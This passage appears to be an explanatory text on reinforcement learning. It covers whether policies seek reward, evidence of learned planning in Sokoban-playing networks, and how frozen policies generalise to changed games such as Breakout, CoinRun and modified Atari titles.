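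Another objection is that researchers add their own selection pressure by adjusting an algorithm until its policies earn high returns and discarding the versions that fail. A policy that sought reward would do well in this process, but so would one that pursued something closely associated with reward, so the pressure doesn't determine which of them survives. The update rule also doesn't prevent a policy from learning to represent reward, especially if its observations include the score. Turner's argument removes a reason for assuming that policies seek reward, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

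Turner prefers "reinforcement" to "reward", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the policy will want. One reader who tried this had trouble describing negative rewards, because in psychology "negative reinforcement" means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant, which is nearly the opposite of what the reader meant.

### Reading a plan from a network

Turner would call a policy's computation agentic only after a discovery about how it works. Researchers have tried to make such a discovery in networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player moves around a small grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Because one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve, doing well seems to require looking ahead.

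In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network design for such problems, the deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version in these studies has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. Training is model-free, meaning that nobody gives the network a model of the game or a search procedure. The trained network still solves more puzzles when it has to wait a few steps before its first move. This suggests that it may use the extra steps to plan, but complicated learned reactions might produce the same effect.

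In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network's memory. To count as planning, they required the network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They deliberately dropped the usual requirement that it have an explicit model of the environment.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan might consist of two labels for each square. One gives the direction in which a box will next leave the square, and the other gives the direction from which the player will next enter it. Either label can also be "never". The true labels are known only after a game ends, so they recorded 3,000 games and trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the labels from the network's memory during play. For each square, a probe takes the 32 numbers in one layer,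 computes a weighted sum for each of the five possible labels and picks the largest.

The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the picture of the board. Classifiers this simple could not work out the solution themselves, so the probes' accuracy depended on information in the network. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at the corresponding place in its memory.

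When the predicted labels were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes or backwards from targets, often several at once. In some games the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the arrows became steadily more accurate at predicting what it would later do. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training as the readable plans appeared.

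### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network stores but doesn't use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They then edited its memory during play. They added the pattern of numbers that the probe associates with "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, and the rates for random patterns of similar size.

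| Layer edited | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits usually worked, and the arrows elsewhere on the board often changed to fit the new route. Results varied widely between random patterns, so the evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer, where the gap is smallest.

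Those levels were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the memory of another DRC network on difficult levels, one move at a time. Their probe for box directions could predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the memory to make the probe predict a particular new direction, the network's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box.

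The probe for the player's own directions was also fairly accurate, but editing with it had the intended effect in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the more generous count. So a probe can read a plan that has little influence on behavior, at least in the form the probe finds. The network also tended to resist bad edits, and when the researchers stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

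### Does the network compare plans?

A policy can have a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In 2024 they found no representation of each plan's value and no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time. How much the network benefited from extra thinking time was also unrelated to how much work a standard search program needed for the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

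A year later, the same group gave a more detailed account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They inspected all 96 channels of the network, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. They found that 59 of these channels represent paths directly, so reading the paths doesn't require a trained probe. If a box is going to move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its path and a "right" channel on the next two.

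The researchers tested the importance of the 59 path channels by repeatedly erasing what these had carried over from the previous step, so that the channels could respond to the current picture but couldn't store a plan. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the other 37 channels were erased in the same way. To check whether the difference was due only to the number of channels erased, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

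The network's weights show how the paths grow. Some connections copy activity from one square to the next in the same direction, and weaker ones allow a turn. They extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until the two meet. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along a path through the same connections and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned model of the game because activity in a "right" channel spreads to the square where a push to the right would take the box.

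They also found a form of competition between paths that they had not seen in 2024. In one level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths are active at first. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a slightly stronger path soon eliminates the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active.

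The network's selection of a route resembles a choice between plans, but the network doesn't seem to compare their expected returns. Sokoban gives a penalty of 0.1 for each step, so a longer route has a lower return, yet activity in the path channels doesn't weaken with a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that path finishes growing and connects the box with the target first, not because the network keeps a running total of penalties. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

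### How far this supports the word "agent"

Taufeeque and colleagues state that this network proves that "agentic" mesa-optimisers exist. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The evidence that the network plans is good. Taufeeque's team could read the plans, trace how the weights build them, and change the network's behaviour by changing the plans. They also found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks that they trained separately. This is the sort of discovery Turner asked for before calling a policy an agent.

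The evidence for a goal is weaker. Turner's example was a policy that plans towards something it represents internally, such as a number of diamonds. The Sokoban network represents where the targets are, and its weights extend paths from them. These experiments don't show that it could plan towards anything else, or that it represents "all boxes on targets" as an outcome to reach by any available means. The network can be said to have the goal of putting boxes on targets, but that goal seems to be built into how it extends paths.

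The reviewer's definition, based on models, plans and execution, fits the network fairly well if a partial model learned during training is enough. It fits less well if the system must still be able to learn new models, because the weights are frozen. If the rules changed so that each push moved a box two squares, the network would probably keep making plans for the old game, because the connections that extend paths were formed for pushes of one square. This prediction follows from the mechanism, but the experiments did not test it.

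The case for calling the network an agent is weaker under the definition based on success in many environments. The network solves unseen Sokoban levels, and its plans adjusted when Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during play. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. But all of these successes were in Sokoban, and the last one required people who understood the network to modify it.

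The network's design also limits what one can infer about other policies. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it makes several passes before every move, so it is well suited to extending paths on a grid. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

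These networks all learned by reinforcement learning, so they are evidence that it can produce planning, but not that it is especially likely to. To answer Turner's question about training the same design in different ways, one could train a DRC network to imitate a skilled Sokoban player's recorded moves and check whether the same path channels develop.

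## What it means for a policy to be general

People use "general" for at least four properties of reinforcement learning systems, and a system can have one of them without the others. For example, whether a network that solves unseen Sokoban levels is general depends on the range of situations considered and on whether the claim is about the network or the algorithm that produced it.

### Four properties with one name

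A learning algorithm may work on many tasks when engineers train it from scratch on each. Procgen, a set of video games with software-generated levels, is a common test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats each Procgen game as a separate problem, and researchers look for an algorithm that does well on all of them. Success would show that the algorithm is general, but it wouldn't show that any resulting policy could play a second game.

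A single policy may also be competent at many tasks it trained on. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a policy needs input besides the current state to tell the tasks apart. The policy may still do badly on anything new, since a large network could store a separate solution for each task. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, tried a multi-task method called Distral on Procgen. It learned the training levels faster but didn't bring the gains on new levels that their own method did.

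Zero-shot transfer is performance in a new context with no further weight updates and no practice there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the name as "zero practice shots". Research on transfer learning and meta-learning usually uses an easier test, in which the system may spend several episodes in the new context before being scored.

In-context adaptation is improvement through memory while the weights stay fixed. For example, a policy that follows the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" comes to favour the better lever, although the rule never changes. Kirk and colleagues count adaptation within a single test episode as zero-shot, because the policy has had no earlier practice in that context. Adaptation that needs several episodes isn't zero-shot under their definition, but Moeini and colleagues include it in their survey.

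A network that adapts in context may be treating a new task as one it saw in training, or it may be using a way of learning that it picked up there. According to Moeini and colleagues, the early systems, from 2016 onwards, did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. One hypothesis is that they identified which training task the new one resembled and acted as if they were in it. In 2023, Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a network to predict the actions in complete records of another algorithm's learning, from its early failures to its later successes. They tested the network on gambling machines whose rewards they had arranged so that the best policies from training would do badly. It learned the new machines almost as efficiently as standard algorithms that update their estimates after every pull. The network seems to have picked up a way of learning, but Moeini and colleagues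 say that nobody yet knows why the recent systems generalise better than the early ones. Most of this work uses small networks trained from scratch on games or robot tasks, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes.

The reviewer of Turner's essay allowed that a frozen policy might count as an agent if its memory let it learn during use. A network that only matches each new task to a familiar one would meet that condition in a limited way, because it would fail to adapt to tasks unlike any in its training.

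### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Measuring how general a policy is requires a precise way to say that two environments are versions of the same thing. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) provided one in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A contextual MDP consists of sets of states, actions and contexts, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context. The context stays the same throughout an episode. Their example is a website that chooses which articles and advertisements to show. Visitors respond differently depending on age, location and so on. When this information is unavailable, it must be inferred from the pages a visitor opens.

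Kirk and colleagues build on this definition. In their version, the context can determine where an episode starts, what the actions do, what the policy observes and what earns a reward. The policy may or may not observe the context itself. In Procgen, the context is the seed, a number from which the software generates a level. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes contextual MDPs as the usual framework for research on zero-shot transfer.

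Let J(π, C) be the average return of policy π over the contexts in a set C. The generalisation gap is then

gap(π) = J(π, training contexts) − J(π, test contexts)

A small gap doesn't mean that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy will probably have a gap of about 0, because it does equally badly everywhere. Researchers can also shrink the gap by making a policy worse on its training contexts. Users can still use the gap to judge how far to trust a training score, which is useful when the real task differs from every available test. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the average return on the test contexts.

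### The can-collecting robot in a new office

Suppose someone moves the can-collecting robot, with its policy frozen at "search when high, recharge when low", to an office where a search brings in 0.5 cans on average instead of 2. Everything else stays the same, so only the first of the policy's two Bellman equations changes:

v(high) = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low))

Since v(low) is still 0.9 v(high), v(high) is now 0.5/0.118, or about 4.2, compared with 16.9 in the old office. Always waiting is still worth 10, the best possible value in the new office.

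With a high battery at the start, the policy's generalisation gap is 16.9 − 4.2, or about 12.7. Slightly more than half of this arises because the new office is a poorer place to collect cans, so even an ideal policy would fall from 16.9 to 10. The remaining 5.8 comes from following the wrong rules. The gap alone doesn't separate these two causes, which is why Kirk and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from its size when rewards differ between training and testing.

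A learner that kept updating could switch to waiting. If it used Q-learning with the earlier step size of 0.1, its entries for a high battery would start at 16.9 for searching and about 16.3 for waiting. Each poorly rewarded search would lower the entry for searching by a little over 0.1, so the robot would try waiting after about half a dozen searches. Both entries would then fall towards 9.5 for searching and 10 for waiting, provided the robot occasionally tried each action.

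People still have good reasons to freeze a policy. Kirk and colleagues argue that current algorithms often need too much experience, or make too many dangerous mistakes, to learn by trial and error in the real world. In high-stakes uses, people may also want to verify or audit a policy before relying on it, and they would have to repeat that expensive work after every update. Even a policy that keeps learning must perform reasonably well when it is first deployed.

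A policy can still adapt after its weights are frozen. Suppose a search always brings in 2 cans in the old office and at most 1 in the new one, and the robot can count its cans. It could search once and, if it found fewer than 2, wait from then on. The table compares this rule with three others, for a robot that starts with a high battery and is equally likely to be in either office.

| Fixed policy | Old office | New office | Average |
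|---|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 16.9 | 4.2 | 10.6 |
| Always wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Read a sign naming the office, then follow the best rules for it | 16.9 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Search once, then wait if the search found fewer than 2 cans | 16.9 | 9.5 | 13.2 |

The policy that always waits has no gap between the offices but has the lowest average. The rule that searches once does almost as well as the one that reads a sign, and loses only 0.5 to the trial search in the new office. Hallak and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their general problem, where a learner that can't observe the context loses something in each new episode before identifying it, however many episodes it has already seen.

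Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a fair test should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test task. The two offices fail this requirement if the policy has no sign to read, because the best first action differs between them and the policy can't yet tell them apart. A low score then partly reflects missing information. With the sign, the offices meet the requirement, and a low score could be attributed to the policy.

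What changed when the robot moved is also debatable. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls a change in the reward function alone a test of "task generalisation". The new office fits this description, because the battery behaves as before and only the expected rewards differ. But the people in the office would say the task is still to collect cans, and there are fewer to find. If the state included the position of every can, the reward for picking one up would be the same in both offices, and the formal description would match theirs. The kind of generalisation involved depends on how the designer defined the state.

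### New samples and unfamiliar conditions

A new context can still be of a familiar kind. In the usual Procgen test, a policy trains on 200 randomly chosen levels of a game and is then scored on levels drawn from the full range. The training levels are a fair sample of the test levels, much like the training pictures for an image classifier. Training on more levels improves the policy's score, whereas replaying the same levels more often helps only up to a point.

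Conditions outside the training distribution are a harder test. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation whose context is friction and gravity. During training, one of these varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is within the training range. With both at 0.5, each value is familiar but the combination is new, so the policy has had no chance to learn how the two interact. Friction of 1.1 and gravity of 1.5 are both outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle entirely unseen values correctly.

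By this classification, the new office is outside the robot's training. The robot trained in only one office, so it had no evidence that the number of cans per search could vary between offices, let alone fall to 0.5.

Expecting a policy to succeed outside its training distribution requires some further assumption. For example, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that small changes in the context change the rewards and the effects of actions roughly in proportion. Its method can then generate artificial experience for contexts near one in which the policy trained. This should work for slightly more friction, but a linear approximation can be badly wrong far from the training context. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method could improve generalisation everywhere, because an assumption that helps with one kind of change may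 hurt with another. On that view, a claim that a policy is general is incomplete unless it specifies the contexts.

Published environments test some kinds of change much more often than others. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the states in which episodes start, such as the layout of a maze, and 29 vary what the policy observes. Only 20 vary the rewards, and 19 vary the effects of actions. Kirk and colleagues also criticise tests in which a seed determines everything about a level. If a policy fails on seed 731, researchers can't tell from the seed whether the layout, the colours or the opponents caused the failure. They recommend environments in which researchers can set such features directly and let software generate the rest.

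### How limited training hides part of the state

A sign naming a robot's office gives the robot the information it needs only if it has learned what the sign means, and training in a few offices may not teach it to read an unfamiliar sign. Ghosh and colleagues use this point to argue that generalisation is harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary classification, even if the new contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts.

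"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" gives the example of a robot that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure until it sees them, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so there the map is always the better choice. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

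Nothing in this task is hidden in the usual sense, since the map identifies the otters' enclosure. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to interpret the map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden part of the state:

1. They start with a prior, a set of environments that might be the true one, with a probability for each.
2. The experience from training rules out some of these environments and makes others more or less likely.
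3. They imagine that each test episode begins by drawing one of the remaining environments at random, without revealing which.
4. The policy must act well on average across these draws.

This imaginary problem is a partially observable MDP, because the policy receives the current state but not the identity of the environment. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge"). They prove that a policy's expected return in it equals its expected return at test time, provided that the true environment was drawn from the prior. The best policy at test time is therefore the best policy for the epistemic POMDP, and it generally needs memory because some information is hidden.

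### Guessing a label until it is correct

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with small pictures of clothing, each with one of ten labels. In each episode, the program guesses the label of one picture. A wrong guess earns −1, and the program tries again with the same picture. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. The researchers trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures and then gave it new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode reached its limit of 20 guesses.

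A smaller version of the task shows why this happens and what harm it does. Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and that, given everything learned in training, the label for a new picture is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

A policy trained in the standard way will always guess A, since a fixed choice is optimal if the picture determines the label. The policy has no memory of its wrong guesses, so it succeeds immediately in 60% of cases and never finishes in the other 40%.

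A policy without memory can avoid getting stuck by guessing at random. Let q be the probability that it guesses A each time. If A is correct, it makes (1 − q)/q wrong guesses on average before succeeding, and if B is correct, it makes q/(1 − q). The overall average is

0.6 × (1 − q)/q + 0.4 × q/(1 − q)

The average number of wrong guesses is lowest when the probabilities of guessing A and B are proportional to √0.6 and √0.4, so q is about 0.55. The average is then 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.98. Tossing a fair coin, which ignores the picture, would give 1, so even the best random rule is only slightly better.

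A policy with memory can guess A first and, if that fails, B. It makes one wrong guess in 40% of cases and none in the rest, so it averages 0.4 wrong guesses.

| Rule | Correct on the first guess | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | no finite average; 8 with a limit of 20 guesses |
| A with probability 0.55 each time | 51% | 0.98 |
| A, then B | 60% | 0.4 |

If each episode allowed only one guess, always choosing A would be as good as any rule. An ordinary image classifier makes only one guess per image, so it can choose the most likely label without tracking its uncertainty. Uncertainty affects the best behaviour only when a guess has consequences for the rest of the episode and the program can learn from them.

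With ten labels, the best rule is to try them in order from most to least likely. Ghosh and colleagues built one version that did this and another that chose labels at random after a wrong first guess. Both did better than the ordinary network on new pictures, although all three performed equally well on the training pictures. Training scores therefore could not be used to predict which version would recover from a wrong guess.

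### From the label task to trained policies

The label task shows that a policy can be optimal in training and still be a poor choice for new contexts of the same kind, but not how often this happens. Ghosh and colleagues prove their general theorems, that standard methods *may* do arbitrarily badly, by constructing suitable cases. In one, training leaves a small chance that an otherwise rewarding action carries a large penalty. Suppose an action's reward is 1 with probability 0.99 and −199 with probability 0.01, and stays the same for the whole episode. A policy that always takes the action is optimal in 99% of the possible environments, but its average reward per step is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1. Choosing with equal probability between this action and one with reward 0 would lose only half as much. The result depends on a rare and enormous penalty, which many tasks don't have.

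The problem also disappears if one policy is optimal in every environment that training hasn't ruled out, because it then doesn't matter which one the policy is in. A policy repeats a mistake forever only if the mistake leaves its observations unchanged. Mislabeling a picture doesn't change the picture, but in many games a bad move changes the screen, and a policy without memory may then act differently.

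The theory also doesn't guarantee that giving a network memory will solve the problem, although *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that memory is in principle enough to handle every form of hidden information. Once a network has learned all its training pictures, it no longer fails on them, so training does little to maintain a good way of recovering from failure. Training on many tasks with memory doesn't automatically help either. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains that meta-learning assumes a range of real tasks, whereas the epistemic POMDP has one real environment and a range of beliefs about it. Designers would have to create the uncertainty deliberately, for example by training the policy in several environments that are all consistent with the data.

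Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, is a rough attempt at this. It trains four policies, each on its own random selection from the training levels, and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these to add up to 1. The combined policy therefore spreads its probability over more actions when the four disagree.

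After training on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games, LEEP earned higher returns on new levels than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, in three games and about the same in the fourth. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO became worse on new mazes as training continued and finished below the random policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

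These results support the argument, but four games are a small sample, and the researchers chose games in which earlier work had found large gaps. Combining policies can also help for other reasons, since an ensemble without the penalty for disagreement also did better than PPO on the maze game, though not as well as LEEP. The results also don't test the advantage of remembering failures, because the theory behind LEEP concerns policies without memory.

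*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) introduced a later method that uses disagreement more directly. It also trains several policies to earn reward, along with a separate policy for exploring. In a new level, the program takes an action if the reward-seeking policies agree on it, and otherwise explores until it reaches a place where they may agree again. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new levels of Heist, a game about stealing a gem from behind a series of locks. The idea is that a policy can memorise the way through a particular maze more easily than a way of exploring mazes.

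## Experiments on policies outside their training environments

The can-collecting robot's move to a poorer office was hypothetical, but researchers have run the same kind of test on real networks. They mostly use video games, because they can change one feature of a game and leave the rest alone. They train a policy, freeze its weights and record its score in the changed game, where a drop is easy to measure but hard to interpret.

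### Small changes to Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained policies on the standard game with A3C, an actor-critic method, and tested them on altered layouts in which the ball moved and bounced as before.

"Schema Networks: Zero-shot Transfer with a Generative Causal Model of Intuitive Physics" compares A3C with the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect instead of a policy. One such rule is that a collision between the ball and a brick brings a reward. The network plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would lead to it. Each rule refers only to objects close to one another, so a rule learned in one part of the screen applies everywhere else. The table gives the average score per episode.

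| Change to the game | A3C, images only | A3C, images and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard game, so raising the paddle or adding a wall did not clearly harm its performance. It is less certain that the changes harmed A3C, because Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for the unchanged game. They trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at 60 frames per second, so its policies may never have played Breakout well. The A3C score of 0.60 also has a standard deviation of about 20, even though it averages only the best two of five training attempts.

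In another of their tests, the researchers avoided the problem of short training by training both methods until neither improved further. Bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one. The bad bricks appeared in random positions during training, but in the test they were all on one side and the good bricks on the other, so a player who knew which colours earned points would aim for the good side. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 points. A3C averaged −3.80 from images alone and 1.55 with object labels, and showed no preference for either side.

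### How many levels prevent memorisation

The A3C policies had trained on only one layout of Breakout. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues asked how many layouts a policy must train on before it can handle new ones. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past pits and monsters to a coin at the far right. Software generates each level from a seed. The coin is the only reward, so a policy's score amounts to the percentage of levels it completes.

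"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" trained policies with PPO for 256 million steps each, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply with a new level every episode. It then tested the frozen policies on unseen levels from the same generator.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
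|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

A policy trained on an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million of them. A policy with only 100 levels therefore played each one roughly 20,000 times. It could learn to react to the scenery of particular levels, and its training score of over 99 did not predict that it would fail a third of new ones. The deeper network scored almost the same on its training levels whether it had 100 or 16,000 of them, but the two resulting policies differed by 31 points on new levels.

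Even the policies trained on 100 levels completed two-thirds of the new levels, so they did not rely on memory alone. Some of the new levels were easy, though, since difficulty varied widely. Spare capacity doesn't fully explain the memorisation, because a deeper network, which has more room to store individual levels, did better on new levels than the three-layer network when both were trained on 500 or more.

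The number of training levels a policy needs to generalize depends on the game. In a maze game, a policy trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, a policy trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on them and 2.2 on new ones. A policy trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both training and new levels, higher than the first policy scored even on its own training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think a policy trained on a large set learns skills on the easier levels that it needs for the harder ones.

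CoinRun later became one of the games in Procgen, where a policy usually trains on 200 levels. Judging by the table, a policy can memorise a great deal when it trains on so few. Tests of this kind use new levels of the same game, so a policy that passes them may still fail when the game itself changes.

### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made games easier or changed them in ways that shouldn't matter, because a policy that fails in a harder game may simply lack the skill. Their software, HackAtari, edits the emulated console's memory while a game runs. For instance, it makes the opponent in Pong lazy by resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous position whenever the ball is travelling towards the player.

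They tested policies from six algorithms on 17 games and 32 variations. Each policy had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames. The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. The table gives scores in the original game, then the changed one, for three of the algorithms: the deep Q-network (DQN), PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed to train on many machines at once.

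| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
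| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Most of the policies' scores fell sharply, while people usually did better in the changed game. But in StarGunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000 when some of the enemies stopped moving. Among the algorithms that learn from the screen image, IMPALA's scores fell the least, though it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people played.

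It isn't clear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method was the reason, but they also write in the main text that it used a more complex network than the other algorithms. Their appendix contradicts this by describing a similar network for PPO, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the network from that of the training.

### Shortcuts and changed images

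Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts, meaning that the policies choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. Pong is their clearest example. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so a policy can tell where the ball is from that paddle alone. In training this works as well as watching the ball. When the opponent's paddle stops following the ball, the policy moves its own paddle to the wrong place. Tools that highlight the important parts of an image would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

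Other drops in score have a simpler explanation. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when its own boxer turned red and nothing else in the fight changed. PPO received the screen in greyscale, so the new colour appeared as a change in brightness, and its network may no longer have recognised the boxer. The drop reflects a failure to handle unfamiliar images and is little evidence about the policy's strategy.

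Hiding colour from the policy can separate the two explanations. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO policies that received only binary masks, which show the shapes of the objects on the screen. They trained these policies for 40 million frames instead of 200 million.

| Change | PPO with the screen image | PPO with object shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
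| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite: floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 |

Hiding colour nearly eliminated the first three drops, so changed images are a good explanation for them. It didn't reduce the drops in Freeway and Frostbite, where the behaviour of the objects changed. Pong is an intermediate case. The policy given object shapes had both paddles in its input and could have used the same shortcut, but it still beat the lazy opponent comfortably. Training on Pong therefore doesn't force a policy to depend on the opponent's paddle.

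Freeway shows how hard it can be to identify a shortcut from a score. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, which should be trivial when the cars are stationary, but PPO scored 8 when the cars stopped on the road. It scored 39, more than in the original game, in a variation whose name indicates that the cars stopped at the edge, so the lack of movement alone was evidently not the problem. The policy may have learned to make the chicken wait until a car in its way passes. This works in moving traffic, but if the car never moves, the picture never changes and the chicken waits forever, much as Ghosh and colleagues' network kept repeating a wrong label. Blüml and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for IMPALA's scores of 35 with the cars on the road and 11 with them at the edge.

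The result in Kangaroo has more to do with the reward. The player is supposed to guide a mother kangaroo to her joey, but also earns points for punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues report that the policies prioritized killing enemies over rescuing the joey, and they regard this as a mismatch with human goals. But the policies had learned what the game rewarded. Removing the monkeys also removed a source of points. The score of 0 shows that PPO had no other way of earning them, which is a limitation, but it doesn't show that PPO had learned the wrong behavior for the original game.

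### Were the people a fair comparison?

Blüml and colleagues needed human players to show that their changes made the games easier. The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most of the policies did badly on them, so the results overstate how often an easier game defeats a policy.
- Everyone played the changed game last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice on the original. Some of the improvement may come from practice.
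- People played the changed game for 15 minutes and could learn as they went, whereas the policies' weights were frozen.
- The sample instruction page for Freeway tells the player that all cars have stopped. The policies got no such hint.
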